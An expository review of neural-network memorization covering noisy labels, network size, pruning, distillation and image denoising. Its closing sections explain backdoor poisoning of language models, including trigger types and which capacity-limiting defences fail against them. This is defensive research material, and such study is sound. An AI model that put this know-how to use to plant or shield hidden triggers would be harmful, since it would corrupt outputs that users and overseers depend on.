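Feldman and Zhang tried a version that takes less compute. They trained a ResNet50 once on all the pictures, froze every layer but the last, and retrained that layer on each subset. Only 38 pictures then had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers had already placed the memorized pictures close to others with the same label. Freezing most of a network therefore does little to prevent memorization if the frozen part has already been trained on the wrong labels.

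### Memorization in networks of 8 to 110 layers

Lukasik and colleagues estimated scores for ResNets with 8, 14, 20, 32, 44, 56 and 110 layers, using 400 random subsets for each. On CIFAR-100, the average score rose up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. Up to that depth, accuracy grew faster on training pictures than on left-out pictures. Deeper networks fitted almost every training picture, so further gains on left-out pictures lowered the average. On ImageNet, the researchers used MobileNets, a family of convolutional networks designed for phones. Even the largest did not fit all the training labels, and the average score kept rising with size.

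The depth at which the average score peaks probably depends on the amount of training data. Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that the expected average score is essentially the gap between training and test accuracy. In ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-100, that gap is 23 percentage points at 20 layers, 29 points from 32 to 56 layers, and 27 points at 110. The subset runs could plausibly peak at 20 layers because fitting 35,000 pictures takes a smaller network than fitting 50,000.

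The average also hides opposite changes in individual pictures. In deeper networks, more pictures had scores near zero, but more also had scores near one. The same happened when Lukasik and colleagues widened a 32-layer network up to 128 times. They sorted the CIFAR-100 pictures by how their scores changed with depth, ignoring changes below a threshold:

| Change in score with depth | Share, threshold 0.05 | Share, threshold 0.10 | Typical pictures |
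|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly constant | 24.3% | 39.5% | Easy, with low scores at every depth |
| Increasing | 17.5% | 29.8% | Ambiguous or mislabelled |
| Decreasing | 14.5% | 10.5% | Hard but correctly labelled |
| Rising, then falling | 31.6% | 18.7% | Hard but correctly labelled |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% | |

The threshold of 0.10 is safer because, with 400 runs, a change of 0.05 could easily be chance. Even together, the decreasing and rising-then-falling groups make up only 29% or 46% of the pictures, depending on the threshold. These counts do not support the claim in Lukasik and colleagues' abstract that larger models memorize most examples less.

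One picture with an increasing score is labeled "willow tree". The 20-layer networks gave that label a probability of 0.74, while the 110-layer networks gave it 0.20 and gave "forest" 0.75. These predictions must come from networks that had not trained on the picture, since the 110-layer networks fit nearly everything they train on. The deeper networks therefore needed to memorize this picture more than the shallower ones did. They needed to memorize a picture of a plain less, because they gave its correct label a probability of 0.86, while the 20-layer networks ranked "caterpillar" highest.

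Above about 44 layers, the networks fit nearly every label, so a rising score there doesn't mean they have stored more wrong labels. Small networks do leave labels unfitted. The 8-layer network fitted only 66% of the CIFAR-100 training labels, but the rest must include many correct ones, because probably far fewer than a third of the labels are wrong. Lukasik and colleagues planted no errors and judged which pictures were mislabelled by looking at them, so they could not count the wrong labels each network fitted.

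### Why rare examples have to be memorized

Feldman argues that a learner must memorize some isolated examples, including mislabeled ones, to come close to the best possible accuracy. In his argument, each class is a mixture of many types. For example, photographs of birds vary by species, angle and background. How common each type is isn't known in advance, and the learner cannot reliably label a type before it has seen an example.

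The following example scales one of Feldman's to 10,000 training photographs in two classes. Half of all photographs come from 5,000 uncommon types, each making up one photograph in 10,000. The other half come from 50 million very rare types, each making up one in 100 million. Knowing the label of one type doesn't help predict the label of another.

About 1,840 of the uncommon types will appear exactly once in the training set, and together they will make up 18.4% of future photographs. A learner that memorizes the single example of each will get those future photographs right. One that does not memorize them must guess and will get half wrong, which adds 9.2 percentage points to its error. The training set also contains about 5,000 photographs of the very rare types. Memorizing these is useless because the types will almost never appear again, but they look just like the useful ones, since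 each is a single photograph unlike any other. The learner can therefore avoid the extra 9.2 points of error only by memorizing all 6,840.

In general, each isolated example that a learner fails to fit adds at least

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

to its expected error, compared with the best possible learner. Here n is the number of training examples and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen type, so τ₁ is the average frequency of a type that has appeared exactly once. It is 0.27/n in the example above. Feldman also calculates it for 50,000 examples and 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. With ten classes, a learner that does not fit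 them has an error about 7 points above the optimum of about 15%.

Wrong labels reduce the benefit of memorizing isolated examples but do not remove it. Feldman multiplies the penalty for not fitting an example by a margin, which is the probability that its given label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. Suppose ten classes are equally likely before the learner sees the label. With 40% symmetric noise, the given label is correct with probability 0.6 and each alternative has probability 0.044, so the margin is 0.56. With 40% pair-flip noise, the margin is 0.2. Both margins are positive, so the learner does best on isolated examples by trusting the given label, even though 40% of those labels are wrong.

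When a mislabelled picture is of a common type, other examples of that type show what its label should be, so memorizing the wrong label is unnecessary and may do harm. An ideal learner would fit the labels of isolated pictures and override wrong labels that conflict with those of similar pictures.

A size limit does not apply this rule, because fitting an isolated picture lowers the training loss about as much whether its label is right or wrong. A small network may be less likely to fit a wrong label when similar pictures have a different label, because it would have to treat that picture as an exception. But if the network is too small to fit all the exceptions, it will also fail to fit isolated examples with correct labels.

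### Where the argument needs a long tail

Feldman's argument depends on a long-tailed distribution, in which uncommon types together make up a substantial share of the data. The types that matter have a frequency of around 1/n, so a learner is likely to see each one only about once but will meet it again. Without such types, failing to memorize isolated examples adds almost no error on new data. Suppose the 5,000 uncommon types in the example were replaced by 100 types, each making up one photograph in 200. Each would appear about 50 times in training. There would still be about 5,000 isolated photographs, but ignoring them would barely increase the error on new data.

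The argument also applies only to labels that the learner cannot work out from the rest of the data. A network with good general features may recognize a bird from a species it has never seen, in which case it does not need to memorize that example. The pictures whose scores fell with depth fit this explanation. How much a learner must memorize therefore depends on the network as well as the dataset.

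*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* seems to offer a counterexample. Arpit and colleagues found that some forms of regularization made networks less able to fit random labels but did not much reduce their accuracy on the true task. Feldman replies that almost all of these networks still fitted the true training labels nearly perfectly, although their test accuracy was at most 78%, so they must still have memorized many individual labels. Only the two techniques that left about 3% of the training labels unfitted showed a clear drop in test accuracy as the ability to fit random labels fell.

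The theory does not establish how many useful isolated examples a real dataset contains. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets, and warns that memorizing errors may reduce performance when noise is high.

### Testing the argument on real pictures

Feldman and Zhang tested the argument by removing memorized examples and retraining. About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random pictures lowered it by about 2.6.

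In a stricter test using the same training runs, Feldman and Zhang measured how much including each training picture changed accuracy on each test picture of the same class. They kept pairs in which the training picture had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test picture by at least 0.15.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test pictures affected | Affected by only one training picture |
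|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

They then trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 without the training pictures in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test pictures, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for almost all of the overall drop. As the theory predicts, each memorized picture helped the network classify a few similar pictures and had little effect on the rest.

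Some of the benefit comes from flaws in the datasets. Effects above 0.4 almost always involved pairs of near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs showed similar subjects from different sources. MNIST has little variety and many examples of each digit, so the theory predicts few pairs there.

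Only about one in 18 of the memorized CIFAR-100 pictures appears in a pair. Most of them may be useless, but the experiment must also miss many useful examples, because the test set has only 10,000 pictures. A type that makes up one picture in 50,000 has less than a one in five chance of appearing in the test set.

Zheng and Jiang (2022) took the theory beyond images in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, the first empirical test of it on language tasks. Lukasik and colleagues cite the results as confirming the theory. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

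### Accuracy on clean data as networks shrink

Practitioners also need to know how much accuracy a smaller network loses when the labels are clean. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced ResNets, reports CIFAR-10 test errors for networks with 20 or more layers. The table also includes CIFAR-100 results from Lukasik and colleagues. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) lists the size of the 14-layer network, and the size of the 8-layer network is extrapolated from that paper's counts.

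| Layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-100 training accuracy | CIFAR-100 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 million | – | 66% | 57% |
| 14 | 0.17 million | – | 82% | 65% |
| 20 | 0.27 million | 91.3% | 90% | 67% |
| 32 | 0.46 million | 92.5% | 98% | 69% |
| 44 | 0.66 million | 92.8% | 100% | 71% |
| 56 | 0.85 million | 93.0% | 100% | 71% |
| 110 | 1.7 million | 93.4% | 100% | 73% |

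On CIFAR-10, a network with less than a sixth of the parameters loses only about two percentage points of accuracy. A network with 1,202 layers and 19.4 million parameters reached 92.1%, less than the 110-layer network, and the paper attributes the lower accuracy to overfitting.

These networks differ in depth, and few of them are very small. Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, varied only the width of a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and trained each size five times. The table shows five of their eight sizes. The last column gives the average accuracy lost per halving of the parameter count, measured from the row above.

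| Parameters | Test accuracy | Points lost per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 4,738,596 | 75.3% | – |
| 1,198,916 | 71.8% | 1.8 |
| 306,900 | 66.5% | 2.7 |
| 80,348 | 56.7% | 5.0 |
| 21,936 | 41.7% | 8.0 |

Accuracy falls steeply below about 300,000 parameters, though there is no sharp threshold. The wrong labels from 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100 would take roughly 50,000 to 230,000 parameters to store, according to the storage estimates, so a network too small to hold them would probably lose ten points or more on clean data. With noisy labels the net loss could be smaller, since the large network would lose accuracy too.

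The size at which accuracy falls also depends on the network's design. A MobileNetV2 with 214,180 parameters reached 51.9% accuracy, while a plain network with 175,336 reached 62.9%.

The losses are uneven across classes. Average accuracy on the five hardest classes was 10% in the plain network with 21,936 parameters, compared with 53% in the largest. But the smallest network correctly classified about 13% of the test pictures that the largest got wrong, calculated from the overlap that Alnemari and colleagues report.

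It was also the best calibrated, meaning its confidence was closest to its accuracy. The average gap was 1.3 percentage points, compared with 11 points at 1.2 million parameters and 8.2 points in the largest network. A small network may be preferable when well-calibrated probabilities matter more than accuracy, although adjusting a large network's confidence after training might calibrate it as well.

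### What pruned networks lose

Pruning can leave average accuracy almost unchanged and still alter many individual predictions. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several pruning levels, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than average accuracy did. They also counted the test images on which the most common prediction of the 30 pruned networks differed from that of 30 unpruned networks.

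| Weights removed | Test accuracy | Classes affected, of 1,000 | Images affected, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The first pruned row is close to what chance would produce. With a significance threshold of 5%, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected even if pruning did nothing. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers barely changed accuracy, yet 58 classes and 2,019 images still counted as affected. At 70% and 90% pruning, the counts are too high to attribute to chance. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated.

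The affected images were already difficult for unpruned networks, which classified only about 40% of them correctly. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to inspect 1,230 affected and unaffected images without telling them which were affected. The label was wrong or impossible to determine from the image for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the unaffected ones. Affected images were also more likely to show several objects (59% versus 40%) or to require a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab (44% versus 9%).

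These are test images, so the study does not show directly which training labels the pruned networks failed to memorize. A changed prediction may be an improvement if the test label is wrong, but most of the affected images had adequate labels.

In a follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker and colleagues used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as age and hair colour. Compressing the network disproportionately affected images with attributes that were rare in the training set. Feldman and Zhang had predicted this kind of harm, because accuracy on a group with few training examples depends more on memorizing each one. Practitioners who limit a network's capacity should therefore check accuracy separately for rare classes and groups.

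Reducing the precision of the weights did less damage than removing them. Using 8-bit integers for weights and calculations gave 76.46% accuracy and affected 119 classes, while pruning 90% of the weights affected 637 classes.

### Distillation: a small network taught by a large one

In knowledge distillation, a small "student" network learns to match the output probabilities of a large "teacher" network instead of the original labels. For a photo of a bee on a sunflower, the teacher might split its probability between "sunflower" and "bee", while the dataset gives only one label. Lukasik and colleagues trained students on CIFAR-100 from two teachers, one with 110 layers and one with 56. Each table cell gives training accuracy, then test accuracy.

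| Student's layers | Trained on the labels | 110-layer teacher | 56-layer teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% / 57% | 65% / 59% | 67% / 60% |
| 14 | 82% / 65% | 68% / 58% | 81% / 69% |
| 20 | 90% / 67% | 78% / 64% | 88% / 71% |
| 32 | 98% / 69% | 95% / 73% | 94% / 74% |
| 44 | 100% / 71% | 98% / 74% | 97% / 75% |
| 56 | 100% / 71% | 99% / 75% | 98% / 75% |

Most students fitted fewer training labels and did better on new pictures. A 20-layer student of the 56-layer teacher matched the test accuracy of a 56-layer network trained on the labels, using about a third of the parameters. But with the 110-layer teacher, the 14-layer and 20-layer students did worse than the same networks trained on the labels.

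Distillation was also more selective than a size limit. For a 32-layer student of the 110-layer teacher, 97% of the pictures with reduced memorization came from the group whose scores had increased with depth, which has the ambiguous and mislabelled pictures. That group makes up only 17.5% of the dataset at the same threshold. Some of the imbalance is inevitable because a score near zero cannot fall much, but it is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

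Lukasik and colleagues suggest that not fitting the hardest examples frees capacity for the rest. However, memorization also fell when a 32-layer network learned from another 32-layer network, so the reduction does not require a student smaller than its teacher.

Results from image generators are similar. Jiang and Zou (2026), in *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models*, distilled diffusion models, which produce pictures by removing noise step by step, into students that need only one step. In their main experiments, the students started as copies of the pre-trained model and so were no smaller. With 5,000 ImageNet training pictures, 17.4% of the teacher's images closely resembled a training picture, compared with 2.7% of the student's, at similar image quality. Since the network's size had not changed, the change in training must have caused this reduction.

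Language models show a similar effect when the student really is smaller than the teacher. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million passages of web text. They then trained two 1.4-billion-parameter models on the same passages: a student that learned from the teacher's probabilities, and a model trained in the ordinary way. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. The teacher memorized 0.33% of the passages, the ordinary small model 0.17% and the student 0.07%. The student also predicted new text slightly better, and two other model families gave the same ranking.

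The student reproduced only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorized and the ordinary small model had not. Both other models had also memorized nearly all the passages the student memorized, which tended to be predictable, easily compressed text. Such passages are not errors, so the experiment shows that distillation reduces verbatim copying but does not show that it filters out false or damaged text.

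The form of the teacher's output also affects what the student memorizes. Borkar and colleagues trained another student on text the teacher had written, without the teacher's probabilities. This student memorized about as much overall as the first, but it picked up 2.7 times as many of the passages that only the teacher had memorized.

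## Corrupted inputs: pixel noise and planted triggers

Small networks have at best a modest advantage when labels are wrong. They do much better at removing noise from a photograph, where the corruption is in the pixels. Planted triggers are harder to deal with because they are regular patterns that even a fairly small network can learn.

### Cleaning up one photograph

*Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2018) showed that a network can remove noise from a photograph without being trained on any others. The network starts with random weights and turns a fixed block of random numbers into a picture. Training adjusts the weights to make the output match the noisy photograph. Each pixel value therefore acts as a training example, and a network that matches all of them exactly has memorized the noise.

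Their standard network has two million parameters, while a colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels has only 786,432 numbers, so the network can fit the noise completely. The method works only because the network fits the picture before the noise. In their experiments, the network matched a natural photograph much faster than it matched random static or the same photograph with its pixels shuffled. One restoration of a compressed image looked best after about 2,400 steps, and by 50,000 steps the network had reproduced the compression flaws too. This is the image version of early learning, and training has to stop before the network fits the corruption.

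*Deep Decoder* (Heckel and Hand, 2018) uses a network too small to fit the noise. The network starts from a 16 by 16 grid with k numbers, or channels, at each position. Every layer mixes the channels at each position, using the same weights everywhere, and most layers then double the grid's height and width by interpolating between neighbours. With six layers, the network has 6k² + 15k parameters. That is 25,536 for k = 64 and 100,224 for k = 128, or about 3% and 13% of the number of values in the photograph.

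A rough calculation shows why this removes noise. A linear model with N free parameters, fitted to n values of pure noise, absorbs on average a share N/n of the noise's energy. For the larger Deep Decoder, that share is about 13%. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), the usual measure of image quality, rises by 10 decibels (dB) when the mean squared error falls to a tenth, so cutting the noise energy to 13% should add about 9 dB. Heckel and Hand measured gains of 8.7 to 9.2 dB on four of the smoother test pictures.

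They also proved a bound for a simplified decoder with one layer and one output channel. If the input has n₀ positions and the output has n pixels, then with high probability the share of the noise energy left unfitted is at least

$$1-20\,\frac{k^2\ln n_0}{n}$$

however long training lasts. The proof uses the fact that each hidden unit is either on or off at each pixel. Once that pattern is fixed, the outputs lie in a space of at most k² dimensions, which can contain only a small part of random noise, and the logarithm accounts for the number of possible patterns. The constant is too large for the bound to cover the sizes they used. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels and a 16 by 16 input, it guarantees that 89% of the noise remains when k = 16, but nothing when k = 64. The better evidence is their experiment with pure noise, which the Deep Decoder still could not fit well after 50,000 steps.

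The table gives results for five of the ten test pictures and averages over all ten. BM3D is a standard noise-removal method that does not use a neural network.

| Picture | Noisy | Deep Decoder, k = 128 | Deep Image Prior | BM3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronaut | 20.6 dB | 29.8 dB | 26.1 dB | 26.2 dB |
| Aeroplane | 20.3 dB | 29.1 dB | 25.0 dB | 25.2 dB |
| Barbara (portrait) | 20.3 dB | 26.8 dB | 24.4 dB | 24.7 dB |
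| Zebra | 21.3 dB | 22.5 dB | 24.8 dB | 22.8 dB |
| Baboon | 20.3 dB | 21.4 dB | 22.8 dB | 22.6 dB |
| Average of ten | 20.7 dB | 27.0 dB | 25.1 dB | 25.7 dB |

The Deep Decoder beat the larger network on eight of the ten pictures. It lost on the zebra and the baboon, whose stripes and fur contain more detail than its few parameters can represent. Fine texture is like rare examples in classification. Both are correct but hard to compress, so a small network discards them along with the noise.

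Ulyanov and colleagues reported higher scores on their own nine pictures, with noise of similar strength. Their network reached 29.22 dB after 1,800 steps, 30.43 dB when they averaged its outputs over the last steps, and 31.00 dB when they also averaged two runs. The colour version of BM3D reached 31.42 dB. Scores on different pictures are not comparable. But averaging added 1.8 dB, nearly as much as the Deep Decoder's average lead in the other test, so the ranking of the Deep Decoder and Ulyanov's network may depend on how they are run.

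The best network size also depends on how noisy the picture is. Heckel and Hand found that k = 64 or 128 worked best when the noisy picture was at about 20 dB. At about 14 dB, which means four times the noise energy, k = 32 worked best, with only 6,624 parameters. They used k = 320, or 619,200 parameters, to fill in missing pixels in pictures without noise. Someone restoring a picture therefore needs some idea of how noisy it is before choosing the network size.

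### Why the structure of images helps

A small network can separate a picture from noise because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, while the noise in each pixel is independent of the noise in the next. This lets the network compress the picture but not the noise. Heckel and Hand tested how well their network, the Deep Decoder, compresses pictures by fitting it to 100 clean ImageNet photographs. With about 3% as many parameters as pixel values, it was slightly more accurate on most photographs than wavelets, the basis of the JPEG 2000 format. With about 13%, wavelets were slightly better.

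The Deep Decoder needs interpolation as well as a small number of parameters to avoid fitting noise. Interpolation is the only step that relates neighbouring pixels. Without it, the network would fit a photograph just as well after its pixels were shuffled, and fitting shuffled pixels is practically the same as fitting noise. If the network copied each value to its neighbours instead of interpolating, it could produce only flat square patches.

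Design matters for large networks too. In a longer version of their paper, Ulyanov and colleagues tested three designs on photographs with real camera noise. Their usual network scored 41.95 dB, compared with 35.05 dB for a similar design called U-Net and 31.95 dB for a ResNet. They suspect that the U-Net fitted everything too quickly, including the noise, and that the ResNet fitted too slowly.

Pruning can produce a small network that keeps more detail than the Deep Decoder. Ghosh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Eye Surgeon*, started with a large Deep Image Prior network and removed weights before training any of them. They learned a probability of keeping each weight that brought the untrained network's output as close as possible to the noisy photograph, with a penalty for straying from the target density. The pruned network produced a blurry version of the picture before it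 was trained. When they trained the remaining weights to the end, the network overfitted little or not at all and did better than a Deep Decoder of similar size.

Pruning after training worked badly here because a Deep Image Prior network has fitted the noise by the end of training, so the large weights that pruning keeps partly encode that noise. Ghosh and colleagues also found that a set of weights chosen for one image could restore others, even from different datasets, so the selection had captured something about images in general.

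### Stopping the large network in time

The main practical argument for a small network is that nobody has to decide when to stop training it. *Early Stopping for Deep Image Prior* points out that most earlier papers reported a large network's peak quality, measured against the clean image, without explaining how to stop near that peak when no clean image is available. Early stopping also helped the Deep Decoder, a small network, but only slightly.

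Newer stopping rules have weakened this argument. *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first considers two photographs of the same scene with independent noise. If the network trains on one, the average squared difference between its output and the other photograph equals its true error plus a constant, so both are lowest at the same training step. With only one photograph, the method uses its colour channels instead. The red and green channels show nearly the same shapes but have partly different noise, so training can stop when the network's red output is closest to the noisy green channel.

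They compared the colour rule with an older one that stops when the output fluctuates least, on the same training runs. Across four image collections and three types of noise, the older rule lost 0.64 to 3.15 dB on average compared with the best possible stopping point, while the colour rule lost 0.16 to 0.71 dB. The improvement was largest on photographs of buildings, where the older rule often stopped too soon. With the colour rule, a large network can therefore come close to its best result without a limit on its size, which matters most for detailed pictures like the zebra.

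### Pictures in a training set

An image classifier's training data may include pictures that are damaged or belong to a different dataset. Classifiers can memorize even pure static, and their tendency to do so depends on more than their size. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (Doan, Gu and Alouani, 2026) compares networks with and without batch normalization, a common step that rescales each channel's values using their average and spread over a batch of examples. This step adds only two trained parameters per channel.

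The networks with batch normalization fitted more of the wrong labels than those without it on all four image datasets. They also fitted all the foreign pictures mixed into CIFAR-10, while the networks without it fitted about 3% fewer. For a ResNet50 on MNIST, leaving out batch normalization lowered accuracy on the wrong labels by 3% to 29%, depending on how many labels were wrong. The difference remained when Doan and colleagues compared networks at the same stage of training or with the same test loss. Removing batch normalization may therefore reduce memorization without shrinking the network, but it can also make training slower and less stable.

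A different concern with image generators is that they may reproduce their training pictures. A diffusion model learns by removing noise from training pictures. If it did this perfectly for those pictures alone, it could generate nothing else. It produces new images only because limits on its size, design or training prevent that perfect fit.

The raw pixels of the CIFAR-10 training set take up about 1.2 billion bits, some 7,400 times as much as 50,000 random labels. A limit on network size could therefore prevent exact copying of the pictures even if it is far too loose to prevent memorization of the labels. However, the Deep Decoder's results show that a recognizable copy of a picture needs only a small fraction of the bits in its raw pixels. A generator can also store a few repeated pictures without storing the rest.

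Training time matters as well as size. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, treats memorization and generalization in diffusion models as a race. This suggests that stopping training early could prevent copying in a large generator, as it does in image restoration. Distillation can also reduce copying without shrinking the network, as in Jiang and Zou's experiments.

### When a backdoor is possible

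Unlike pixel noise, a backdoor trigger is the same, or nearly the same, in every planted example. A network therefore needs only enough spare capacity for one extra rule that links the trigger to the planted output, and it does not have to memorize each example.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, defined this spare capacity for problems with two classes. Their measure, memorization capacity, counts groups of inputs that never occur in ordinary data, such as photographs with a trigger added. It is the largest number of such groups to which the chosen type of model can give any combination of labels while still classifying all ordinary data correctly.

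They proved that a backdoor attack can succeed if this number is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker, but not if it is zero. If the capacity is k, an attacker can plant k different backdoors at once. The number of planted examples the attacker needs depends on the complexity of the model type but not on the number of clean examples, so they can be a tiny share of a large dataset.

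A linear classifier has spare capacity when the ordinary data don't vary in every input dimension. For example, if the corner pixels are black in every image in a collection of handwritten digits, the classifier can give those pixels any weight without changing its answer for any ordinary digit, so those weights can carry a backdoor. In general, if the inputs have d dimensions but the ordinary data vary in only s of them, the memorization capacity is at least d − s. It can be zero when the ordinary data fill the whole input space, because every change to the classifier then changes some ordinary answers.

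The theorem sets a strict standard for preventing backdoors by limiting network size. Reducing the memorization capacity from 1,000 to 1 would still leave a backdoor possible, and a practitioner who doesn't know the correct classifier cannot tell how much capacity is spare. The proof assumes that the model type includes a perfect classifier for the task and that the learner fits every training example, so it does not cover networks too small for the task or training that ends early. A practical defence can use the second exclusion to keep a network from learning the trigger even though it has the capacity to do so.

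### Fine-tuning through a bottleneck

In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) tested such a defence on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. They started with clean weights and fine-tuned the model (trained it further for a particular task) on text datasets that contained planted examples. One task was to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

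They froze RoBERTa's weights and trained small added parts instead. Adapters are small extra layers, prefix-tuning adds trained vectors for the model to read alongside the text, and LoRA adds to a weight matrix the product of two much thinner matrices. Zhu and colleagues then generated all the weights of the added part, listed in one long vector V, from a short one:

$$V = P_2\,\sigma(P_1 e)$$

Here e is a trained vector, P₁ and P₂ are trained matrices, and σ is an activation function. P₁ reduces e to a bottleneck 1 to 256 numbers wide, and P₂ expands these numbers into V.

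When the triggers were meaningless words, narrowing an adapter's bottleneck from 32 to 4 lowered the attack success rate on film reviews from 97.15% to 8.11%. Accuracy on clean sentences fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%. The model misclassified about 6% of clean sentences, so most of the remaining 8% may be ordinary mistakes rather than effects of the backdoor.

The bottleneck does not reduce the number of trained parameters or restrict the possible values of V, although Zhu and colleagues describe the method as reducing the model's capacity. P₂ contains one trained number per bottleneck unit for every weight in V, so a bottleneck of 4 involves at least four times as many trained numbers as an ordinary adapter. Because V is a single list and P₂ can take any values, even a bottleneck of 1 can produce every possible V.

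The bottleneck must therefore limit how far V moves in ten passes through the data, which limits effective rather than representational capacity. This is probably because each weight in V is a sum with one term per bottleneck unit, so it changes less at each step when the bottleneck is narrow. Narrowing the bottleneck would then be similar to lowering the learning rate.

### Other triggers, shorter training and lower learning rates

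The defence worked much less well when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of a word. With LoRA and a bottleneck of 1, the attack success rate was 42% when 10% of the training examples were planted and 66% when 20% were. Word triggers reached only 14% even when 12.5% of the examples were planted. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a changed sentence structure is easier to learn because it alters the whole sentence.

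They also fine-tuned all of RoBERTa's weights with fewer passes through the data or a lower learning rate. The table compares the three approaches on film reviews with two other triggers, a fixed sentence and a biblical writing style. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then accuracy on clean sentences.

| Setting | Fixed sentence | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, bottleneck of 32 | 100% / 94.6% | 86% / 94.7% |
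| LoRA, bottleneck of 4 | 98% / 94.0% | 62% / 94.0% |
| LoRA, bottleneck of 1 | 42% / 92.8% | 61% / 91.4% |
| All weights, 10 passes | 100% / 94.9% | 86% / 94.2% |
| All weights, 1 pass | 35% / 90.8% | 62% / 93.8% |
| All weights, learning rate 0.00002 | 100% / 94.8% | 86% / 94.2% |
| All weights, learning rate 0.0000005 | 61% / 91.6% | 42% / 91.8% |

A single training pass worked best against the fixed sentence, while the lowest learning rate worked best against the biblical style. The bottleneck of 4 that had stopped the word triggers was almost useless against the fixed sentence. Zhu and colleagues still found the bottleneck somewhat more useful overall, because fewer passes or a lower learning rate barely helped in some cases, such as sentence-structure triggers in news articles.

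All three approaches rely on the model learning the main task before the trigger. Zhu and colleagues saw this order in RoBERTa, and think pretraining helps because the model already has useful features for the task. They note that other researchers found that an image classifier trained from scratch learned the planted examples first. In their test with an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, combining fewer passes with a lower learning rate gave some protection against a small patch but lowered accuracy somewhat. It did not work against a faint pattern blended into the whole picture.

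The restrictions also make the model less accurate on legitimate but uncommon data. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film-review sentences with 464 news articles to be sorted by topic, all correctly labelled. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 1 lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 92.2% on the reviews and from 95.4% to 71.2% on the news articles. The lowest learning rate had much the same effect. Anyone using this defence should therefore test the model separately on the less common kinds of text it has to handle.

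### Choosing the setting without knowing the trigger

A defender has to choose the bottleneck or learning rate before knowing whether there is a trigger, or what kind. But when Zhu and colleagues compared their approach with four other defences, they reported results from the narrowest bottleneck for the fixed-sentence trigger and from the lowest learning rate for the biblical-style trigger. The comparison therefore probably overstates how well their approach would work in practice.

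Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the same objection in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*: simply reducing capacity requires careful settings for each attack. Zhu and colleagues had already found that ordinary LoRA and adapters did not protect RoBERTa well. Wu and colleagues tested ordinary LoRA on BERT (2018) and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (2023), using film reviews of which 10% were planted. The table gives attack success rates.

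| Trigger | BERT, no defence | BERT, LoRA | Llama 2, no defence | Llama 2, LoRA | Llama 2, MuScleLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 95% | 66% | 98% | 17% | 11% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 96% | 100% | 94% | 14% |
| Sentence structure | 94% | 53% | 96% | 78% | 27% |
| Writing style | 77% | 57% | 99% | 94% | 39% |

MuScleLoRA, their own method, used the same settings against every trigger on a given model. It combines LoRA with a rescaling step that speeds up learning of the main task. It also uses a few dozen examples known to be clean, and each training step moves the weights mostly in the direction that improves the fit to those examples. On Llama 2, accuracy stayed above 94%.

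In this method, limiting the trained part of the model with LoRA helped mainly in combination with some trusted, clean examples. For rare-word triggers on BERT, LoRA alone left an attack success rate of 66%, and following the clean examples without LoRA left 90%. Using both reduced it to 25%, and adding the rescaling step reduced it to 13%. The full method lowered accuracy to 86.5%, from 91.3% without any defence.

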